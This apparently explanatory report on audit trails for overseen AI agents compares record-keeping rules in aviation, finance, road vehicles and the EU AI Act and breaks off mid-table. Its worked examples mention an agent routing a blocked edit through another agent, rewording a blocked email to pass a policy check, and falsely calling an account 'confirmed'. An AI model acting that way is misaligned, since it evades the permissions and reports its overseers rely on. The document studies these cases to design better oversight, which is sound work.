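# Audit trails for human oversight of AI: recording what the system did, what the human knew and what the human authorised

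## What is an audit trail for an overseen AI system, and what is it for?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone who was not present reconstruct and check what happened. The glossary entry *audit trail* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly requires a computer system's record to be good enough for a reader to reconstruct the events around an operation, from its start to its results.

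An overseen AI system acts under the responsibility of a person who can allow, change or stop what it does. Its audit trail has to cover both the system and that person, because an investigator will want to examine the conduct of both after a bad outcome. The action record shows what the system received, did and changed. The information record shows what information was available to the person and what the screen displayed. The approval record shows who permitted which action, within what limits and when.

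Some published schemes do not record the information the approver had. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, that audit logs capture the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome of the decision. The requirement does not include what the approver saw. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running many AI systems together in which the record of a human decision does include the information presented, along with the approver's authority and the decision itself.

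The idea comes from the account book and the flight recorder. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) links the word "accountability" to bookkeeping and traces the concept to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Aviation contributed the flight data recorder, which captures several types of data each second. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and autonomous systems that would continuously record sensor readings and internal status, arguing that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft open standard for such a device. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, argued for audit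 trails for AI in general, but judged them "not yet a mature mechanism" and asked standards bodies to write requirements for safety-critical uses. These proposals dealt mainly with the machine and how its makers built it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives human decisions as much weight as technical records, with a trail that links those records to approvals, waivers and attestations. Most of these approvals, though, are for training or releasing a model rather than for a single payment or email.

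### Agents, harnesses and decision points

Single actions matter most when the AI system is an agent. An agent, usually built on a language model, carries out tasks by using software tools. The model only produces text, so to send an email or run a command it writes a tool call, which is a single request that other software carries out.

That other software is the harness, which gives the model its tools, enforces permissions and passes on the model's actions. Some engineers use the word more narrowly, for the code that manages the model's instructions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses it for the whole layer in which "delegated authority becomes executable", and that wider sense is more useful here. A harness can hold a tool call until a person has looked at it, and it can record what happened next.

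The transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. It is the obvious source for an action record, but it is not enough by itself. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An action record has to include the outcome, taken from a source other than the agent's own statement.

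A decision point is a moment at which a person could have allowed, changed or stopped an action. Whether one existed depends on timing. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint that appears after a payment "records consent too late". A trail should also mark the decision points at which nobody did anything, because a missed intervention, where a person could and should have stopped an action but did not, may otherwise leave no entry.

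Public documents give little detail about where these moments fall. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 of them, monitoring traces in 37 and the placement of checkpoints in 6. They chose their sample for its detail, so it does not represent the field, and companies may well have checkpoints that they do not describe. Still, an outsider reading these documents would learn far more about how agents act than about where a person could have stepped in.

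### A supplier payment

Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department proposes paying a supplier €48,000. The supplier's bank details have just changed, and the money would go to the new account. The harness holds the payment until an employee approves it. The employee's screen shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the account is new. The employee approves the payment after four seconds, and it goes through.

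A changed account may mean the supplier has moved banks, or it may be a sign of invoice fraud. If the supplier later complains that it wasn't paid, an investigator would start with these three records.

The action record would contain the invoice and supplier file that the agent read, the tool call with its payee, amount and account number, and the bank's confirmation of the transfer. It would also show where the new account number came from, such as an email or a colleague's earlier edit to the supplier file. Without an action record, the bank statement would still show where the money went, but nobody could tell whether the agent had introduced the new number or merely used it. Nobody could confirm that the agent had sent the payment the approver accepted, either.

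The information record would preserve the approver's screen, which showed the name and amount but not the change. It would also show whether the approver could have found the change elsewhere, such as behind a link they did not open, and how long the screen was displayed before they clicked. Without this record, it would be unclear whether the approver ignored a red warning about the new account or the screen showed no warning, because the agent's tool call and the approver's click would be the same in both cases.

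The approval record would state which employee approved the payment, when, and what they accepted. It would show whether that employee had the authority to release €48,000 alone, and whether the approval covered the account number or only the name and the sum. Without an approval record, the investigator would know that a screen displayed the payment and that the payment went out, but not whether anyone approved it. The harness might have released the money under a standing rule for known suppliers, or the agent might have bypassed the check.

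*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the reasoning behind these gaps as a short proof. It compares two possible complete histories of a period that have identical records, where a claim is true in one history and false in the other. A rule that uses only the records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". The paper applies this proof to claims that a person validly approved every action, but the argument applies equally to the missing screen.

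In one of Zhao and colleagues' teaching examples, a firm's rules require a person to approve every document before its agent emails it out. For one email, no approval can be found, and a storage migration has wiped out the approval server's log for that hour. They say it would be an error to report a breach, because a person may have approved the email even though no record survives. The lost log counts as a failure of record-keeping, which is a separate finding.

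*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can tell from the record whether the rule was kept, however many other events the system logs. For example, if the company requires approvers to accept the account number as well as the amount, but its approval entries have no field for the account number, those entries cannot show whether staff followed the rule.

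Even a full set of records does not establish what the approver understood, and Zhao and colleagues list this as a limit of the evidence. Approving an invoice in four seconds suggests that the approver checked very little, but a clerk who had been expecting it all week might not need longer.

### Accountability and learning

The company will probably want to use these records both to hold someone to account for the €48,000 and to make another bad payment less likely.

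Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the supplier payment, the approver could be the actor and the finance director the forum. The company is also an actor, with its auditors as the forum.

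Under Bovens's definition of accountability, consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose any. That possibility separates being held to account from handing over information. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because a company can publish everything without any particular body scrutinising it. A complete set of payment records would also fall short if nobody with authority ever questioned it.

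Learning requires different information. To redesign the approval screen, the company has to know how many payments approvers accept in a morning, whether they ever open the supplier file, and what they assume the agent has already checked. Most of this is habit and ordinary error, and much of it will never appear in a log, so it has to come from the approvers. "I never look at the account number" may be the most useful thing an approver could tell the designers, but it would also be the most damaging thing to admit at a disciplinary hearing, so an employee who expects punishment has good reason to keep quiet. Some industries try to protect such candour with a just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes that people report while still punishing recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing.

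Bovens treats learning as one of the aims of accountability, alongside democratic control and the prevention of abuse of power, so he does not set the two purposes against each other in quite this way. The prospect of sanctions pushes officials to look for better ways of working, and others in similar posts learn from public scrutiny what people expect of them. But he warns that too much emphasis on integrity and control can lead to a proceduralism that hinders reflection.

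Designers have often assumed that one record will serve both accountability and learning from failures. A NIST bulletin (1997) lists individual accountability and problem analysis among the objectives of audit trails. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the ethical black box would help determine accountability and prevent the same accident from happening again. The assumption is fair for a robot's internal data, because sensor readings are the same whether or not anyone faces a penalty, but the prospect of a penalty does change what people tell an investigator.

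### Monitoring, debugging logs and auditability

Live monitoring takes place while there is still time to act. A monitor on the accounts agent might have detected the new bank details and held the payment, which would have helped the company more than any later inquiry. The company would still have needed a record. Nian and colleagues write that "A blocked action still needs an explanation", and there must also be a trace of any action that goes ahead.

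The same software can do both jobs. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool from their own group that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record as it does so. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

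Debugging logs and audit trails have different readers. Developers write debugging logs to find faults, and keep whatever helps with that. Ojewale and colleagues observe that the usual tools for tracking machine-learning work often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. A debugging log for the supplier payment might record that the call succeeded and how long it took, but omit the account number to save space. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* distinguishes logs from audit records by how they are treated, not by what they contain. A log is whatever the software outputs, while an audit record is evidence, with rules for how long it is kept, who may read it and how it is protected. A debugging log can become part of an audit trail, but somebody has to decide to include it, preferably before an incident.

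Nian and colleagues also distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it is achieved when an auditor can tell whether the system followed its policies and who or what was responsible for any breach. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to make those judgements. The paper breaks auditability down into five conditions, from recoverable actions to protected evidence. Auditing means using the evidence to reconstruct what happened and reach a verdict.

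Their central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". Their definition of accountability is less demanding than Bovens's, since it requires an auditor who can reach a finding but leaves out consequences. The claim also holds under his stricter definition, because a forum without evidence can ask questions but has little basis for judging the answers. However, auditability does not guarantee accountability. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log may be evidence within an accountability procedure without being the procedure. The company could have a perfectly auditable payments agent and still have nobody responsible for asking about the four seconds.

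## What records do aviation, finance, road vehicles and AI law already require?

Regulators already require airlines, investment firms and carmakers to keep records of automated systems and the people in charge of them. The rules developed separately, and each industry's rules emphasise a different part of the audit trail. Aviation has the most detailed records of actions, and its newest rule also covers what the pilots' screens displayed. European finance has the clearest rule for recording who made a decision, even when it was an algorithm. Road-vehicle rules focus on when control passes between the driver and the car. The EU's AI Act will require logs of what high-risk AI systems do, but it seldom requires a record of what the person overseeing them saw or decided.

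### Aviation

An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders, one for data and one for sound. For airliners built since August 2002, US rules require the flight data recorder to store at least 88 measurements, called parameters, including altitude, airspeed, the positions of the pilots' controls and whether the autopilot was on. Parameters that can change faster need more frequent readings. Altitude and airspeed need one reading a second, while vertical acceleration needs eight because a hard landing is over in a moment. The recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data.

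This makes a very good action record because the list covers both the pilots' controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so an investigator can usually tell a pilot's input from the autopilot's.

The cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's microphones, the radio and the background sound in the cockpit. On many aircraft it keeps only the last two hours, and investigators have lost recordings to overwriting. It is the closest thing aviation has to an approval record, though only for decisions that somebody speaks aloud. For example, if a controller clears the crew to descend and a pilot reads the clearance back, the recording shows who permitted the descent and to what altitude.

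Many airlines also fit a quick access recorder, which holds similar data, often with more parameters, and which ground staff can easily copy after an ordinary flight. It has no crash protection because airlines use it mainly for routine data reviews. International rules require operators of large aeroplanes to run a data-review programme but let them choose the device.

None of this equipment was designed to preserve what the pilots' screens displayed. A flight data recorder might hold the correct airspeed while a faulty display showed the captain a different one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has a manual on the problem. According to the catalogue GlobalSpec, which reproduces part of it, data and voice recorders miss some pilot actions and many kinds of silent communication, such as a crew member pointing at a fluctuating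 gauge.

In 2018, ICAO's governing council adopted a requirement to record the cockpit displays themselves. The proposal, as described by Aviation Today (2017), covered aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 59,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes). A crash-protected recorder would capture the primary flight and navigation displays, the displays for monitoring the aircraft's systems, and the crew's use of switches and selectors. ICAO's *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings* explains how to comply and notes that such recordings have already helped investigators find the causes of some accidents.

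Engineers can use screen capture to record an electronic display, including any virtual buttons. For physical switches, ICAO's *Doc 10101 Corrigendum № 1* (2021) allows the flight data recorder or a cockpit image recorder, and also discusses switches that make a distinctive sound.

Few passengers will fly on an aircraft with this equipment for some time. The standard covers only designs whose manufacturers applied for type certification on or after 1 January 2023. Type certification applies to a design rather than to each aircraft, so airlines can keep buying new aircraft of older designs without display recording. National authorities also have to put ICAO standards into effect. Singapore's authority, CAAS, includes crew-interface recordings in its flight-recorder rules, along with data, voice and data-link recorders.

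Cameras are more controversial than screen captures. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended cockpit image recorders for large airliners in 2000, after accidents in which existing recorders left the pilots' actions unclear. Pilots' unions objected that footage could leak or be used in disciplinary cases. Manufacturers can meet ICAO's display rule without filming anyone, so the rule largely avoids this objection. For cameras that cover the general cockpit area, ICAO's guidance suggests a view that leaves out the heads and shoulders of seated crew.

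Pilots also worry about who can obtain the recordings. *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, points out that ICAO's rules on accident investigation protect "cockpit voice recordings" and "airborne image recordings" but define neither term. Each state therefore decides what counts, and only some protect everything recorded in a cockpit. IFALPA wants the protection to cover any cockpit recording, whatever device made it.

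The accounts employee who approved the €48,000 payment could raise the same objection, because recordings of the approval screen would show an employer how long each employee spends on each invoice. Aviation's experience suggests deciding who may use such recordings, and for what, before installing the equipment.

### Finance in Europe

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, took effect in January 2018. One of its technical standards, RTS 22, sets out what an investment firm must report to its regulator about each transaction by the end of the next working day. Besides the price, quantity and time, the report has separate fields for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it.

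Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares and passes the order to an algorithm that splits it up and chooses where to trade. The firm would enter the manager's national identifier in the investment-decision field and the algorithm's code in the execution field. If a different algorithm had picked the shares, its code would replace the manager's identifier. The firm fills in the investment-decision field only when it trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money, because otherwise the client made the decision.

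When several people make an investment decision together, the standard requires the firm to name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria set beforehand. The firm must do the same when a person and an algorithm share the execution. Each algorithm's identifying code must be unique to its set of software code or trading strategy, and the firm may not reuse it for another algorithm. These rules prevent a firm from shifting responsibility after a bad trade, or at least make the shift visible.

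However, each field holds a single name. A regulator can see that the firm considers an algorithm responsible, but not whether a trader was watching it or had any real chance to step in. To identify the people behind the algorithm, the regulator has to check the firm's internal records. Under RTS 6, another MiFID II standard, a person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm's deployment. Firms must also record the date and nature of each material change to the software, who made it and who approved it. So people approve the algorithm and its versions, and that approval covers the individual trades. A company could treat its payments agent in the same way, but then nobody would have specifically approved the €48,000 payment.

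Trading venues keep similar records under RTS 24, covering orders as well as completed trades, with the same two fields for the investment decision and the execution. They record each new order, modification, cancellation and rejection. A regulator looking for manipulation needs the cancelled orders because a trader can mislead a market with orders that never trade. An AI agent's audit trail similarly needs to include the actions that the agent proposed and somebody refused.

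MiFID II requires firms to record telephone calls and electronic messages about client orders and their own dealing. These records may show what a trader knew, but firms have no general duty to record what traders saw on their screens.

The clocks used to timestamp these records must also be synchronised. RTS 25, the clock standard that came with MiFID II, limited how far they could differ from Coordinated Universal Time. The limit was one second for voice trading, one millisecond for most electronic trading and 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds) for high-frequency trading. High-frequency traders also had to timestamp events to the microsecond.

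Even under this strictest limit, two firms' clocks can differ by 200 microseconds, if one is 100 microseconds fast and the other 100 microseconds slow. When their records place events less than 200 microseconds apart, the timestamps alone cannot prove which came first. With a one-second limit, the uncertainty is two seconds, which would be fine for a clerk approving invoices but too coarse to establish the order in which several fast AI agents reacted to one another.

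### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint findings nearly five months later, on 30 September. They reported that a large investor had started to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as volume rose.

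The case shows why a field naming the decision-maker needs context. A person chose to sell and accepted an algorithm with no price limit, while the program set the pace of the sales. A record of only the final trades would omit the instruction that largely explains them.

The investigation was slow partly because no single system followed an order across all the US markets, so regulators had to assemble data in different formats from many exchanges and firms. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator to build one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, and CAT links these reports into the order's full history. It is also designed to identify the customer behind each order, but not to show what a trader's screen displayed.

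The database's 2025 budget was over $248 million, more than four times the annual operating cost of $55.8 million estimated in 2016, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails*, a summary of an SEC document. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding model, which set who should pay for the database, as InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reported.

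The SEC has since cut back the requirements. An order of September 2025 eased the duty to provide linked order histories on the day after trading, according to *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that a further amendment in March 2026 lets the operators delete data more than three years old, relaxes processing deadlines and caps spending. The approved budget for 2026 was about $156 million, 37% below the 2025 figure but still nearly three times the original estimate.

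Some of these savings slow down reconstruction, which the system was built to speed up. But a delay of a few days is still much better than five months, and regulators may rarely need a complete history by the next morning. Deleting old data, however, can't be undone, and this becomes a problem when an investigation reaches back more than three years.

Privacy has been as contentious as cost. The original design would have stored investors' personal details in the same system as their trades. Brokers worried about hackers, and civil-liberties groups worried about surveillance. In 2024 investors sued in a Texas federal court, arguing that the collection was an unconstitutional search. On 13 January 2026 the SEC approved an order allowing the system to stop collecting and keeping many kinds of personal information, including names, addresses, social security numbers and account numbers. PolicyRisk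 notes that regulators can still link trading activity without this information.

This is a useful precedent for approval records. An audit trail needs to show when the same person approved two payments, but the main database may not need that person's name. A company could store a code for each approver and keep the key elsewhere, to be used only in an investigation.

In late 2026, more than 16 years after the flash crash, the system worked, but the SEC was still asking what it should contain and who should pay for it. The SEC had begun a comprehensive review in April, and Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) lists funding, purpose, governance, cybersecurity and civil liberties among the topics. In August the operator, CAT LLC (2026), asked the SEC for permission to recover certain costs from the last of four development milestones.

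### Road vehicles

When a car that drives itself for part of a journey crashes, it can be unclear whether the driver or the system was in control. To help settle this, countries that apply UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, require each car with an automated lane-keeping system to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Automated lane-keeping systems steer, brake and accelerate on suitable roads, and the driver has to take over when the car issues a transition demand.

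Doherty (2021) reports in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that a UN working group agreed that this kind of device should record enough about the system's status and failures to establish the cause of a crash and to identify the status of both the automated system and the driver.

Under Regulation 157, the device records when the driver activates the system and when it switches off. It distinguishes use of the off switch from an override by steering, braking or accelerating. It also records each transition demand and its reason, such as a planned motorway exit, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It makes separate entries for emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe faults. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second.

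For example, the device might record a transition demand at 17:04:10 because of an unplanned event, a steering override at 17:04:16 and a collision at 17:04:17. An investigator would know that the car had signalled the driver to take over before the crash and that the driver had taken the wheel. One-second accuracy is limiting, because a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time. The entries also would not show whether the warning was loud or clear enough, or whether the driver had time to understand the traffic.

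The device therefore contains part of an information record, because it shows that the car issued a demand but not exactly what the driver saw and heard. It also records decision points well, because it logs a demand even if nobody answers.

An event data recorder, the older type of crash recorder, stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around an impact. The UN rules for it, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the car's location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. These exclusions protect privacy, and engineers can still use the data to study how crashes injure people, but it would be much less help to a court that wanted to know who was driving.

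Liability was not the main aim of the DSSAD either. According to a UN session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the working group decided that the device should primarily monitor safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control. The parent committee agreed that the data could also serve secondary purposes, including liability. In practice, the same entries help both safety researchers and claimants' lawyers.

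Germany legislated before the UN did. Since 2017, section 63a of its Road Traffic Act has required cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the position and time whenever control changes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

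A 2021 amendment to German law went further for vehicles with no driver. Each has a technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can switch it off. If the vehicle cannot continue by itself, it can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of these approvals, and the commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. The list of 13 kinds of data also includes network delay, which matters if the supervisor was looking at an old picture, but not what the supervisor's screen displayed.

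This arrangement closely resembles one in which an AI agent's harness holds a tool call for approval. The data required by the German rule would show that a supervisor approved a manoeuvre and when. But if the supervisor's screen had left out a cyclist, the data might not show that.

UN negotiators have been extending the data requirements to a wider range of automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises recommendations to combine time-stamped events with continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movement and sensor information. This would bring together much of what the two older devices record separately. The UN's world forum on vehicle rules endorsed the guidance in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*, 2025), and negotiators then moved it into annexes of the planned regulation on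 automated driving systems. Chen and Hynd's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025) describes British work on the specification, which covers both safety monitoring and incident investigation.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems across many industries, including AI for hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and AI safety components in certain products. The agent that proposed the supplier payment would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying invoices.

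None of the Act's logging duties applies yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and compliance guides written before that summer may still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They did not change the wording of the logging and oversight articles.

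A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An employer could therefore still be using a hiring system in 2029 that isn't legally required to keep logs, although developers update AI products so often that many will lose the exemption.

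The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks or substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For most systems, the article sets no other requirements for content, such as a sampling rate, clock accuracy or list of fields, so the provider has a lot of freedom to decide which events are relevant.

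Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is the exception. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. This is the Act's most specific rule about recording human decisions, and it resembles the fields in financial records that identify the decision-maker.

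Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, nobody may act on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the requirement as disproportionate. The logging rule refers to the people involved in that verification, so if a country waives the second check for its police, there is some doubt about whether the system must still log the one officer who looked at the match.

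For high-risk systems in general, Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require a record of what was on the screen, of a warning or of an overseer's decision to accept the output. A provider might log overrides because they help with monitoring, but a deployer that wanted to prove its oversight was real would often need to keep more records than the Act requires.

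Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets this minimum for providers, and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets it for deployers. Other laws can change the period, and both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is short for a hiring system, since an applicant may take a long time to suspect unfair treatment. The limit to logs they control is another weakness, because neither duty clearly applies if the software runs on a third company's servers and that company holds the only log.

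Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets a stricter approval rule for police who use biometric identification to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They must ask for permission beforehand or within 48 hours, either from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are subject to independent review, unless they are making an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. They must also document each search in the police file and report their searches annually. A regulator could therefore compare the search with the permission given, which the Act does not make possible for ordinary high-risk decisions.

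Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents immediately. Freshfields, a law firm, summarises the outer limits as 15 days in general, ten days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* allows an incomplete first report if a full one follows. The provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects the system as evidence, which matters because a log may not be enough to reproduce what a model did.

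The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The reporting duty covers high-risk systems, but the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a regulator probably could not enforce the duty fully before then. Once those rules apply, investigators will depend on logs whose content the provider largely chose.

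The EU's AI Office supervises, among others, many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus also gave the office the power to order the operator of such a system to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. An early order could save logs that the operator would otherwise delete after six months, but it cannot recover information that nobody logged.

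### Logging standards and US law

Technical standards may specify some of what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, sets out common requirements and a model for organising the information. Voting on its draft closed on 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in its project entry *Artificial intelligence*, but still labels the European version a final draft.

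A separate European standard, EN 18229-1, is more closely connected to the Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft covers how to choose events through risk management, what deployers need for monitoring and the special rules for remote biometric identification. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for support. In June 2026 the European draft was still out for public enquiry, an earlier stage than its international counterpart had reached. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Until then, providers can use the drafts as a guide, at their own risk.

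The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 12, but older rules for particular industries still apply when a company adds AI. The Food and Drug Administration's Part 11, from 1997, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails for many electronic records in drug and medical-device companies. The trails must show when an operator created, changed or deleted a record, and a change may not hide the earlier entry. This is a strong rule for human edits, but it was not designed for AI agents that make the edits on someone's behalf.

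California has gone further on AI specifically. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. These records could support an individual's complaint. Since January 2026, a separate state law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, generally within 15 days. Neither the employment regulations nor SB 53 requires a record of what a human reviewer saw.

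The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | The machine's actions | What the person was shown | Who decided | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | At least 88 parameters on newer US airliners, with sampling rates to suit each | Displays and switch use, on new designs only | No separate field; spoken decisions on the voice recorder | In force; display recording covers designs submitted from 2023 |
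| EU finance (MiFID II) | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades, with strict clock limits | No general duty to record screens; calls and messages only | A person or algorithm for the investment decision, and another entry for execution | In force since 2018 |
| US finance (Consolidated Audit Trail) | The path of each order across markets | No screen record | The firm and customer behind the order | Operating with reduced requirements; SEC review under way |
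| Lane-keeping cars (UN Regulation 157) | Activation, shutdown, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and faults | That the car issued a transition demand, and why | The driver's activation or override, without a name | In force since 2021 |
| Driverless vehicles (Germany) | Position, speed, system status and other data | No screen record; network delay only | Times of the supervisor's manoeuvre approvals | In force since 2021 |
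| High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | No specific duty | Verifiers of remote biometric matches; permission for some police searches | Logging from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

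## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an AI agent did?

The EU AI Act leaves most providers to decide which events to log, and an agent can produce many. Paying one supplier can take dozens of model responses and tool calls, and a mistake in an early one may not be noticed until after the payment.

### One run, step by step

Suppose the accounts agent read the €48,000 invoice and an email, apparently from the supplier, giving a new bank account. It tried to change the account number in the supplier file, but the harness blocked the change because the agent had no permission to edit supplier records. The agent then passed the job to the records agent, which maintains those records and made the change. The accounts agent proposed the payment and the employee approved it. The bank's system timed out on the first attempt, so the harness sent the payment again.

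The action record should start with the task, who assigned it, and the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions for the agent. The agent's attempt to edit the file was ordinary diligence if the system prompt required it to keep supplier details up to date, but a serious fault if the prompt prohibited changes to the file.

The record must also include the version of everything that shaped the agent's behaviour: the model, its settings, the harness, the permissions in force and the descriptions of the available tools. The company should log both the model it requested and the model that responded, because the two can differ.

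The record must also include the exact context, meaning all the text the model received before each response. A language model has no access to anything from earlier in a run unless the harness sends it again. The harness assembles the context for each response from instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results, and often cuts or summarises the text to fit the model's input limit. Suppose the supplier file ended with a note to confirm any change of bank details by telephone, and the harness cut the last few lines. An investigator who read the whole file would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the note, when the model had never received it.

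The record should hold a copy of each document the agent retrieved, or a reference to a fixed version, along with the search that found it. A link is not enough. The supplier file changed during this run, so a link would lead the investigator to the new account number.

The record of each tool call should include its arguments and its result. If the harness fills in or alters any arguments, the record should include both the model's version and the version the harness sent.

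The log needs a separate entry for each retry. If an agent retries a €48,000 payment after the connection fails, the bank may have already processed the first attempt, in which case the supplier receives €96,000. A log that kept only the successful attempt would not explain the extra debit. Both attempts should carry the same payment reference so that reviewers can match them and the bank can recognise a repeat.

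Blocked attempts are easy to leave out of the record because nothing happened. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second try. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. In the accounts run, the refusal is probably the most revealing event, because without it, the records agent's edit looks like routine maintenance.

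When one agent hands a task to another, the record should show which agent made the request, which agent did the work, whose permissions it used and the exact wording of the request. The wording matters because it may contain a false claim. For example, an accounts agent might ask for an update to "the confirmed account number" when nobody has confirmed it.

Finally, the record should include the action's effects, which here are the bank's confirmation and the supplier file's contents before and after the edit. Somebody will need the old account number to undo the change. Shi and DiFranzo recommend tying every description of an action to one identifier, so that later explanations stay linked to the underlying event. If the payment carries that identifier, someone can trace the supplier's complaint directly to the right run.

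### Traces and spans

Engineers record these events as traces, because a plain list would be hard to follow, particularly with two agents at work. A trace records one run and consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model response or a tool call, and has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. It also carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier and that of the span that started it, so software can draw the run as a tree. When an agent calls a program on another machine, it can pass these identifiers along so that the other program's spans join the same tree.

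OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises this kind of data, defines common names for spans and fields in its generative AI conventions. Under those conventions, the main spans of the accounts run would look roughly like this.

| Span | Started by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
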